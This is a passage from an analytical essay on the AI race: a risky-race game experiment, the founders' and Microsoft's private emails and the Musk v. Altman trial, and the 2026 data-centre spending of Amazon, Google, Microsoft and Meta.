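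In every round, both players chose between a Safe move, which took them forward one step, and an Unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half. They also earned a small payment each round, which was 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

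But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64.0%.

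The prize may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always play Safe get 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of losing everything is only 10%, so the average payoff for that player is about 99 units instead of 59.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the full analysis, which accounted for each player's first move, the coefficient for the opponent's last move was 0.607 (p = 0.002). This means that for someone who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would turn a 50% chance into 65%.

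The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. In the same analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048), a result just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the other full analysis, which left out the first move, the effect was not statistically significant (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players have just played Safe. When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead linked being ahead with more Unsafe play.

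The type of analysis the researchers had preregistered gave similar but weaker results for both patterns. Neither reached the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.057 for the opponent's last move and p = 0.064 for race position).

The title therefore overstates the evidence. "Drives" implies a cause, but the experiment varied the risk, not who was behind. Players fell behind because of their own and their opponents' earlier choices, and those choices may also reflect what kind of players they were. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal effects. A stronger test would be to put some players behind at random and see whether they take more risks.

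The experiment also recorded players' moves but not their feelings. A player who is half a step behind can draw level with one Unsafe move if the opponent plays Safe, so a calm person might choose it as readily as a frightened one. Unlike in the models above, an Unsafe winner in the game could lose only their own earnings of a few pounds, so they faced a different choice from a chief executive who risks a disaster for everybody.

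Players may also behave differently under the same rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the race with language models and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Whether companies are players in a game

Each of these models treats a company as a single player with one set of goals, but real companies don't work that way. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, staff and largest investor wanted different things, and their fight determined the company's final decision. A chief executive who would rather pause may keep going because the best researchers would otherwise leave for a rival. In that case, the race depends on the researchers' choices as much as on the company's.

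The scores in a game are also guesses, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. In the two-company example, two racing companies were no more likely to cause a disaster than one. But companies in a close race may cut corners, as they do in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the chance of disaster is 20% with one racer and 30% with two, a company that joins the race scores −27 on average, and one that stays out scores −26. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does, so the dilemma disappears.

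*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has long questioned the comparison with an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good for the people doing it, even if they are selfish. Calling it a race and moving as fast as they can does not show that winning would be good for them. Leaders can be well informed about AI and still be wrong about what they would gain from racing.

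Real companies can also share technology, merge, let rivals inspect their work or ask a government to impose rules on all of them. A model in which the only choices are to race or pause omits these options, so it can make a race look more inevitable than it is. The pressure to race is still real, and inspections and binding rules are useful partly because they give rivals in a stag hunt the assurance they lack that the others will cooperate.

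The models also usually begin with the competitors already in place, while in reality somebody chose to found each company. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. An extra team can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. When teams know nobody's capability or everyone's, an extra team always adds to the danger unless the race is already completely safe. Someone who founds an AI company to make the technology safer also adds a competitor, and so makes it safer overall only if they reduce the risk by more than the extra competition increases it.

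## Why the companies were founded: private letters and the argument that someone else would build it

OpenAI's founders knew they were adding a competitor, and they discussed their reasons in private emails. Most of these emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", according to the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Since AI was coming anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-style pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth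 a conversation.

Google worried them because it had bought DeepMind, Hassabis's company, the year before. In his email, Altman expressed fear of AI having the wrong owner, since he named one rival he did not want to win. Musk shared that fear and also disliked losing. In February 2016, he told OpenAI's other founders that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. When Brockman asked him two days later how much to pay researchers, Musk answered that OpenAI would hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

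This fear affected OpenAI from the start. Musk wanted the founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. He proposed paying each of them $100,000 to $200,000 more a year, and the founders raised salaries by $100,000 the next day.

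### Who would control OpenAI

By OpenAI's account, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. That August, their AI system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. Altman later testified that Musk was impressed and immediately said they had to find far more capital, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Could anything but profit steer AI*. The founders began to plan a for-profit company, but they couldn't agree who would control it.

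Musk wanted more than half of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" for himself and Brockman. They had started OpenAI partly because Musk feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they told Musk that his plan could also give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him.

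They also questioned Altman, asking why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. And they criticised themselves for letting the prospect of making money in two or three years affect their decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI should keep the moral high ground and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left the board the next month, after failing to persuade the others to join Tesla. That December, he put the chance that OpenAI would matter beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" without dramatic changes.

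OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, addressed the fear that the wrong owner would control AGI. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Typically, this would happen when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would still have to decide whether to trust the other project.

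### Microsoft's letter

Microsoft's fear was commercial. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" He had noticed Amazon's cloud business among the donors. The technology news site GeekWire found the message among more than 200 court documents, which also show that Microsoft was then reluctant to pay. In 2017, the company turned down OpenAI's request to supply computers for its Dota project because of the cost. In January 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He also worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and speak badly of Microsoft as it left.

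On 12 June 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, to explain why he had changed his mind about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, another Google research group (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of them while they were competing to win games. "That was a mistake," he wrote. He began to take them seriously when Google built language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

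Scott's main example was BERT, a Google language model whose larger version had 340 million weights. Microsoft had the design but needed about six months to train its own copy, because its computing systems were not good enough. Meanwhile, Google was putting BERT into products and moving on to larger models. Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures of how well it answered questions, and Gmail's automatic completion was "getting scarily good". As Scott studied the gap between the two companies, he "got very, very worried". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

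Nadella replied that evening and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". The same month, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony. They warned that it would be "time-consuming and risky" for Microsoft to build its own programme without OpenAI. The board agreed, although Gates had wanted the company to develop the technology itself.

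Scott had been calm until he looked closely at how far Microsoft was behind Google, and what he learned frightened him. Microsoft had worried about missing out on OpenAI since the day OpenAI launched, but it made its large investment only after his assessment. His email is therefore evidence both that AI's leaders act on knowledge and that they act on fear of being left behind.

In the readable parts of the email, Scott discusses search, Gmail, computing systems and staff, but not who should control AGI or whether it could be dangerous. Much of the email is blacked out, so he may have discussed those subjects there. The difference from OpenAI's letters matters because Microsoft could settle a commercial fear by investing in OpenAI to catch up, but a share of Google's profits would not have reassured someone who thought Google might rule the world.

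Microsoft's fear returned after the investment. In April 2022, as the company prepared to invest $10 billion more, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computer's software, and Microsoft later overtook it. Microsoft also hoped for a large profit. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's account of Nadella's testimony.

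### Anthropic and xAI

The evidence about Anthropic's founding is weaker because it comes mainly from what Amodei has since said in public. He gave a full explanation in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, he and other OpenAI researchers noticed that simple AI systems kept improving across many tasks when they used more data and computing power. They expected this to continue even when a model cost billions of dollars to train, which would make AI important to the economy and to national security. He said OpenAI's leaders mostly accepted the prediction, but his group did not feel the leaders were taking seriously the need to build the technology well. The group left at the end of 2020 to do that themselves.

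Amodei and the other researchers who left OpenAI started a competitor because they thought a company training its own powerful models could show others how to do it properly. They could have stayed and argued, or worked on safety at a university. Their motive was not quite a fear of being left behind, since Amodei did not say that OpenAI was about to win.

Musk's reasons for starting xAI are harder to establish. In February 2023, he apologised to Altman for attacking OpenAI in public but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The next month, he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By 15 May, according to an email that Internal Tech Emails also published, he was telling staff at Twitter, which he then owned, that xAI should pay for the AI chips they were buying. He may sincerely have wanted everyone to pause and decided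 to build when they didn't. But a pause would also have helped a new company catch up, and either motive would have led him to act the same way.

### The argument premise by premise

The founders' reasons for building AI despite its dangers can be set out like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The people who would otherwise build it would do it worse.
3. If we take part, the result will be better.
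4. Our taking part will not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
5. We should therefore build it.

Altman wrote down the first two premises in May 2015, but neither he nor Musk examined the fourth in these early emails. A little arithmetic shows why it matters. Let *w* be the chance that the new company wins, *d* the amount by which its victory would lower the chance of disaster compared with a rival's, and *c* the amount by which extra competition raises that chance whoever wins. Founding the company makes the world safer only if

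w × d > c.

Suppose a new company has a 25% chance of winning and would lower the risk by 20 percentage points if it did. On average, it lowers the risk by 5 points, so it does more good than harm only if the extra competition adds less than that. A company can also lower the risk by setting an example that makes its rivals more careful. If *w* is the chance of winning, *d* the reduction in risk from winning, *b* the reduction from setting an example, and *c* the risk added by competition, the company does more good than harm when *w* × *d* + *b* > *c*.

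One company could hardly have prevented AI's invention, but it might have affected when AI arrived. Ten more years would have given safety researchers much more time. When OpenAI was looking for money, few rich companies were trying hard to build AGI. Scott told the court that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. If founders and investors build AI because they expect others to, as Harris argues, OpenAI helped fulfil Altman's prediction that somebody would build it anyway.

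In Altman's defence, Google already had DeepMind, plenty of money and more computers than anyone else. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI could not have stopped Google by staying out. The premise that someone else would build it was even stronger for Amodei in 2020 and for Musk in 2023, but partly because OpenAI had sped up the race by then.

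Each founder thought the last one would do a worse job of building AI. Musk and Altman distrusted Hassabis, then Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk. Amodei's group lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, and Musk later sued those leaders while building xAI. They can't all have been the safest choice, and people who want power have an obvious reason to think well of themselves.

But some founders may still have been right. Amodei had worked for the people he distrusted, so he had better evidence than Altman had about Google in 2015. Musk also had a reason he gave in April 2016, when he wrote that no one company or person should control AI. Someone who believes this could reasonably start a rival to Google even if Google's leaders were trustworthy, though a second company also means a race.

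**Taking part makes the result better.** Good intentions may not survive the need for money. In 2015, OpenAI's founders promised research free from any need to make a profit. In 2019, they created a company that capped its investors' profits, but Hood pointed out that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". Microsoft, which had contributed 85% of the money, gained an effective veto over major decisions. According to notes by Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, the goal people inside OpenAI cited most often by 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next investment depended on it. After refusing to let Musk control the company, the founders gave Microsoft a good deal of power over it, although a Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval.

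Anthropic is the best case for the premise. Amodei says that it paid for research into how models work internally for years before this had any commercial value, and published the results. He also says that Anthropic was the first company with a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous, and that the other companies followed within months. If so, Anthropic made the industry somewhat safer without having to beat its rivals. Amodei is judging his own company, and a rival that copies a policy may not copy the care behind it. But other companies did publish such policies, so the case doesn't rest only on a founder's good intentions.

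The emails are evidence against the premise that taking part does not speed up the race much. Scott named OpenAI alongside DeepMind and Google Brain as the groups whose ambition had impressed him. OpenAI, which was founded to counter Google, then gave Microsoft a quicker way to catch up than building everything itself. Within six months of the first investment, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

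Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Musk had hired from OpenAI for Tesla, gave a related warning in January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it kept publishing its research but couldn't seriously compete with Google, which could easily copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. Later that year, Google's researchers built BERT partly by improving on a method OpenAI had published a few months before, so OpenAI's own work contributed to Scott's alarm about Google in 2019.

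One could reply that Scott worried mainly about the gap with Google, which would have existed without OpenAI. Microsoft might have spent the money on its own research, as Gates wanted, though that would probably have taken longer. The founders of later companies have a better reply, because each joined a race that was already moving fast and affected its speed less. Amodei was also worried enough about starting a race to delay Anthropic's first model. But Anthropic and xAI still compete with OpenAI for researchers, chips and customers.

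The last two premises are also hard to satisfy together, because a company too small to speed up the race is unlikely to win it. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that to win, OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". A founder who plans to make AI safer by winning will therefore tend to increase both *w* and *c*. Setting an example may require less speed, although rivals will probably pay little attention to a company that has fallen far behind.

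Altman's argument supported creating a rival to Google more strongly than it supported ignoring what OpenAI's arrival would do to everyone else. Anthropic's founders had better evidence about the people they distrusted and a better plan for influencing them. The case for xAI is the weakest of the three. Several companies were already competing when it entered, so it was less needed to prevent a monopoly, and Musk has given less evidence that it would make the others more careful.

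### What the trial showed

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and betraying the charity he had funded. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026.

In 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that the founders had one chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*. At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked him why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit.

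Musk's testimony also damaged the idea that he was defending a principle. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that AI would kill everyone if people out for profit had any control over it, but later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. Bloomberg Government reported that Altman attributed Musk's attacks to jealousy and to Musk having started a competitor.

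The evidence suggests that a desire for power only partly explains why OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit company in 2017. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI governance, asked whether anybody believed that love of humanity was driving any of this and answered, "It's power." Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quotes him and largely agrees. The founders did fight over power, and at least one of them thought about becoming a billionaire. But they could not raise billions of dollars a year from donations, so computing costs would have pushed them towards investors whatever their motives.

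On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

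### How far to trust the letters

Lawyers choose which private papers the public gets to read. Musk's side picked most of the exhibits about Microsoft, and GeekWire calls them a partial record selected to support his claims. Scott's email came out earlier, in the US government's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Its exhibit number begins with DX, which usually marks a defendant's exhibit, so Google's lawyers may have chosen it. They would have wanted a rival's admission that it had fallen behind through its own mistakes.

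Brockman's journal shows how much the choice of excerpts can matter. A court filing by Musk quoted Brockman as writing that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published more of the same November 2017 entry, and in context Brockman seems to be giving himself a reason not to do it. Musk's filing also quoted Brockman as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but the longer notes show that he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose.

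The longer passages do not clear Brockman, however. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. Marcus, in *What matters (or should matter), at the Musk-OpenAI trial*, thinks the journal shows that Brockman deceived Musk. OpenAI replies that Brockman was worried about making a promise he might break, and that he never made it. OpenAI also quoted selectively, leaving the line about reaching $1 billion out of its post.

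The founders also wrote for particular readers. In May 2015, Altman was looking for a rich backer, and Musk was already known for his fear of AI. An email that named Google as the danger was a good way to recruit him, whether or not Altman worried about Google as much as Musk did. Scott wanted Microsoft to spend heavily, which gave him a reason to make the gap with Google sound alarming. Nadella's reply suggests that he already wanted the deal, so Scott's email may have done more to help him justify the decision than to help him make it. Several of Musk's emails end by arranging to talk, so some of the frankest discussions probably left no record.

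A statement deserves more trust when the writer stands to lose something by making it. Scott admitted to his boss and Microsoft's co-founder that he had been wrong, and he had little reason to make that up. When Sutskever and Brockman told their main donor that he might become a dictator, they risked losing his money, and they did lose it. Economists call this a costly signal, because someone who did not hold the belief would have too much to lose by faking it.

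Even that signal is hard to interpret. By refusing Musk, Sutskever and Brockman kept one man from controlling AGI, but they also kept their own power and a chance at much larger stakes in the company. Brockman gives two of these reasons, choice and "the economics", in the same passage of his journal, and he may not have known which mattered more to him.

Scott's fear is easier to check than Altman's. Microsoft could count the months it took to train a copy of BERT and compare its search results with Google's. Altman feared something worse, that Google would misuse AGI, but nobody could test that in 2015 because AGI did not exist, and his email gave no evidence for it.

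## Spending on data centres: panic, imitation or calculation

Outsiders can compare what a company spends on data centres with what it earns from them, whereas nobody could check Altman's fear of Google in 2015. Panicking executives would spend without much regard for returns. Executives who were imitating one another would let their budgets follow their rivals' budgets. If they were calculating, their budgets would follow demand, and they would build fastest when customers wanted more computing power than their companies could supply.

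### How much the four largest companies spend

Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capital investment in 2024. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how their spending plans for 2026 changed during the year.

| | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October | Spent in third quarter | Rise from a year earlier |
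|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | 118% |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | 114% |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | about 30% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | 80% |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210 | 84% |

Microsoft's growth rate is the one that the other figures imply.

Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), and Google spent around $90 billion. Melissa Otto of S&P Global put that year's spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion, which may cover more than these four companies. She expects $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry slows down.

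Financial analysts underestimated these budgets. In October 2025, they expected Meta to spend $97 billion in 2026, according to Newsday. Its plan is now more than 40% higher. They expected Alphabet, Google's parent, to spend $115 billion to $120 billion, but in February it announced $175 billion to $185 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026).

### Where the money comes from

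A year ago, the four companies could easily pay for their data centres out of their ordinary business. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital expenditure) was $209 billion in the year to September 2025 but only $62 billion in the following year. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in.

Hyperscalers are also borrowing more. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that they would issue more than $305 billion of bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that this is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that the Bank also counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers.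 Even if the usual four had borrowed the whole amount and spent it all on data centres, it would cover only about two-fifths of their planned spending for 2026, so they still pay for most of the building from their own businesses.

However, much of what the companies owe is not in bonds. Meta has a 20% share of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will pay about $8 billion of this and rent the data centres from 2028 and 2029. Other investors will provide the remaining $33 billion, which they can do largely because Meta has promised to be the tenant. Arrangements like this keep much of the borrowing off the hyperscalers' own balance sheets.

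The Bank puts the hyperscalers' debts and commitments at more than $4 trillion. Faisal points out that the companies will get computers and buildings for the money, so this total is not a forecast of losses. By the end of September, Google alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations.

Spending commitments on this scale affect whether a leader is free to slow down. If every frontier AI company agreed to pause next year, Google would probably still have to pay for much of what it has ordered. Google may have calculated calmly before signing the contracts, but they now make a slowdown more expensive.

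Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. A cloud company buys chips and rents them to AI companies, which pay partly with money from investors. Some of those investors are cloud companies, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. Chip makers sometimes invest in their customers too.

Sales figures can make demand for AI look stronger than it is. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can then report $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Its stake in the AI company may be valuable, but only if the AI company finds enough customers of its own.

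### How executives justify it

In July 2024, an analyst asked Alphabet's executives whether they might be building too much. The company's capital expenditure had nearly doubled in a year, to $13.2 billion a quarter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said no, because the risk of under-investing was much greater than the risk of over-investing (Fierce Network; SiliconANGLE, 2024). According to SiliconANGLE, he added: "Not investing to be at the front has a much more significant downside." Alphabet now spends almost four times that amount each quarter.

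Zuckerberg made the same argument in more detail on a podcast in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years, a company that had built as though it would take five would be "out of position" for what he expected to be the most important technology in history. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) also quotes him as saying that a collapse was "definitely a possibility", because past infrastructure booms had ended that way. In another interview that year, Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that a bubble would be expensive but "not necessarily the end of the world".

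Both men are describing a company that loses more by missing a boom than by overspending. Zuckerberg gave a rough figure for the cost of overspending but not for the cost of being late. If Meta would waste $200 billion without a boom, and the boom had a 50% chance of coming, building made sense only if being late would cost more than $200 billion. If the chance was 10%, being late would have to cost more than $1.8 trillion. Without his estimates of the chance and the loss, outsiders can't tell whether he had done this calculation or was expressing a fear in financial terms.

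Altman was also talking about a bubble by then. "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth," he told The Verge, and he considered AI such a kernel. But he was worried about investors' excitement and the high valuations of some AI startups, which is different from doubting his own company's plans.

By October 2026, executives at the cloud companies were talking mostly about customers. Amazon said its cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, admitted it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said "that's not the world that we live in".

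Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it presents its results. Amazon and Google did not mention it that quarter. Executives choose their words for investors, so the count is weak evidence of what they believe in private. It does show that the two companies publicly justify their spending by cloud sales, which investors can check every three months, while Zuckerberg's case depended partly on when superintelligence would arrive.

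### Meta's bet

Meta comes closest to panic. In April 2025, its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg was unhappy with the direction of its AI work. He asked Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI, for advice and later put him in charge of a new laboratory. Late that year, as Zuckerberg recalled, Meta's leaders discussed spending "$100 billion, $200 billion". They were excited about the new laboratory's progress, but "we haven't seen the models yet", he told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*.

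Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, was worried enough to take Wang aside several times at a meeting in Hawaii. By his account, she told him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" and that the model had to work. Meta then planned to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as it had in 2025.

The timing fits the fear of being left behind, because Meta raised its spending after its rivals had overtaken it and before it had a model good enough to catch up. However, any company that trains a frontier model has to pay for the computers before it can see the result. Li's warnings also show that someone senior had thought hard about what would happen if the bet failed, which people in a panic tend not to do. The story comes from Zuckerberg and Wang, who told it while celebrating the launch of Muse Wonder, Meta's first frontier model, and they would probably have described the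 decision very differently if the model had failed.

It is too early to say whether Meta's spending has paid off. People downloaded its AI assistant app, Muse, more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. But Meta says Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, and will be profitable only once the company has cut its running costs to less than a tenth of their current level and built up its revenue. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly* (Tangermann, 2026), published in July before the Muse app came out, quotes Mike Proulx, an analyst at Forrester, who compared Meta's spending with its failed investment in virtual worlds and said the company was again "spending ahead of proven product demand".

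In Meta's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg says that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Revenue rose by 26% from a year earlier, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which AI can improve without a frontier model. Revenue growth was also 26% a year before, when Llama 4 was still Meta's latest attempt at a frontier model. The advertising results justify some spending on AI but don't show that the extra tens of billions for Muse were a good investment.

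### Whether budgets follow demand

Calculation better explains the three cloud companies' spending. Revenue at Google's cloud business rose by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the rise to demand for AI. Revenue more than doubled in the third quarter. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer.

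In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late. If the companies had built too much, they would have idle computers and falling prices by now. The AI companies that rent much of this capacity have also found paying customers, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew faster than superforecasters had expected.

However, a shortage depends on the price. An AI company that charges less than its computers cost will attract more users than it could at a profitable price, and its investors will pay the difference. Some of today's demand would disappear if those investors wanted their money back. A shortage in 2026 also does not prove that customers will want all the computing capacity the companies have ordered for later years.

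### Whether budgets follow rivals

Between January and July, Amazon raised its spending plan for 2026 by 10%, and the midpoints of Meta's and Google's ranges rose by 10% and 11%. Imitation could explain such similar increases, but so could stronger demand for AI or more expensive chips, because the companies sell to many of the same customers and buy similar equipment.

Testing whether the companies copy one another requires cases where one changed its budget for a reason that did not affect the rest. Microsoft's late deliveries in October are such a case. If its rivals were copying its budget, they should have reduced theirs too, but Amazon and Google did not change their plans. However, all three companies reported within about a day of one another, which left Amazon and Google almost no time to react, so their first plans for 2027 will be a better test.

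Amazon's spending more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, while Microsoft's rose by about 30%, so the companies are not matching each other dollar for dollar.

Rivalry can still push up spending even if companies don't copy each other. When computing power is scarce, a customer that Google turns away may sign a contract with Amazon and stay for years. Google then loses the customer because it built too little, and losing customers this way is what being left behind would mean. In a shortage, an executive who follows demand and one who fears a rival will therefore make almost the same decision. They would act differently only if demand weakened while rivals kept building, which has not happened yet.

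### What investors wanted

Reactions to the companies' results in 2026 suggest that shareholders were not punishing companies for holding back, and so that pressure from shareholders does not explain the spending.

| Month | Company | Change to its plan for 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Meta | Raised the minimum by $5 billion | Fell more than 11% in five days |
| October | Meta | Raised the minimum by another $5 billion | Rose more than 5% |
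| October | Microsoft | Cut by $5 billion | Rose about 4% |
| October | Alphabet | None | Fell almost 13% |
| October | Amazon | None | Fell about 7% |

Investors reacted in October more to sales and profits than to the size of the budgets. Meta and Microsoft did better than analysts had expected, and Alphabet and Amazon did worse. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value on the worst trading day in its history, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Investors worried that people may ask an AI system instead of using Google Search, where growth had slowed to 12%. Google therefore has a well-founded commercial fear of being left behind, separate from the question of who builds superintelligence first.

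Meta's shares had also fallen in October 2025, after it announced higher spending, and it then planned a budget nearly twice as large for the next year. Founders control Meta and Alphabet, so neither company has to change course when investors complain. Microsoft and Amazon have no such protection, but Amazon has promised to spend more in 2027 despite falling share prices.

Apple has shown that a very large technology company can stay out of the contest, spending far less on AI infrastructure than the four hyperscalers. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, called the decision an experiment when he spoke on the podcast Sharp Tech. He argued that Apple either had given up a long-held principle or did not expect AI to disrupt its main business very much.

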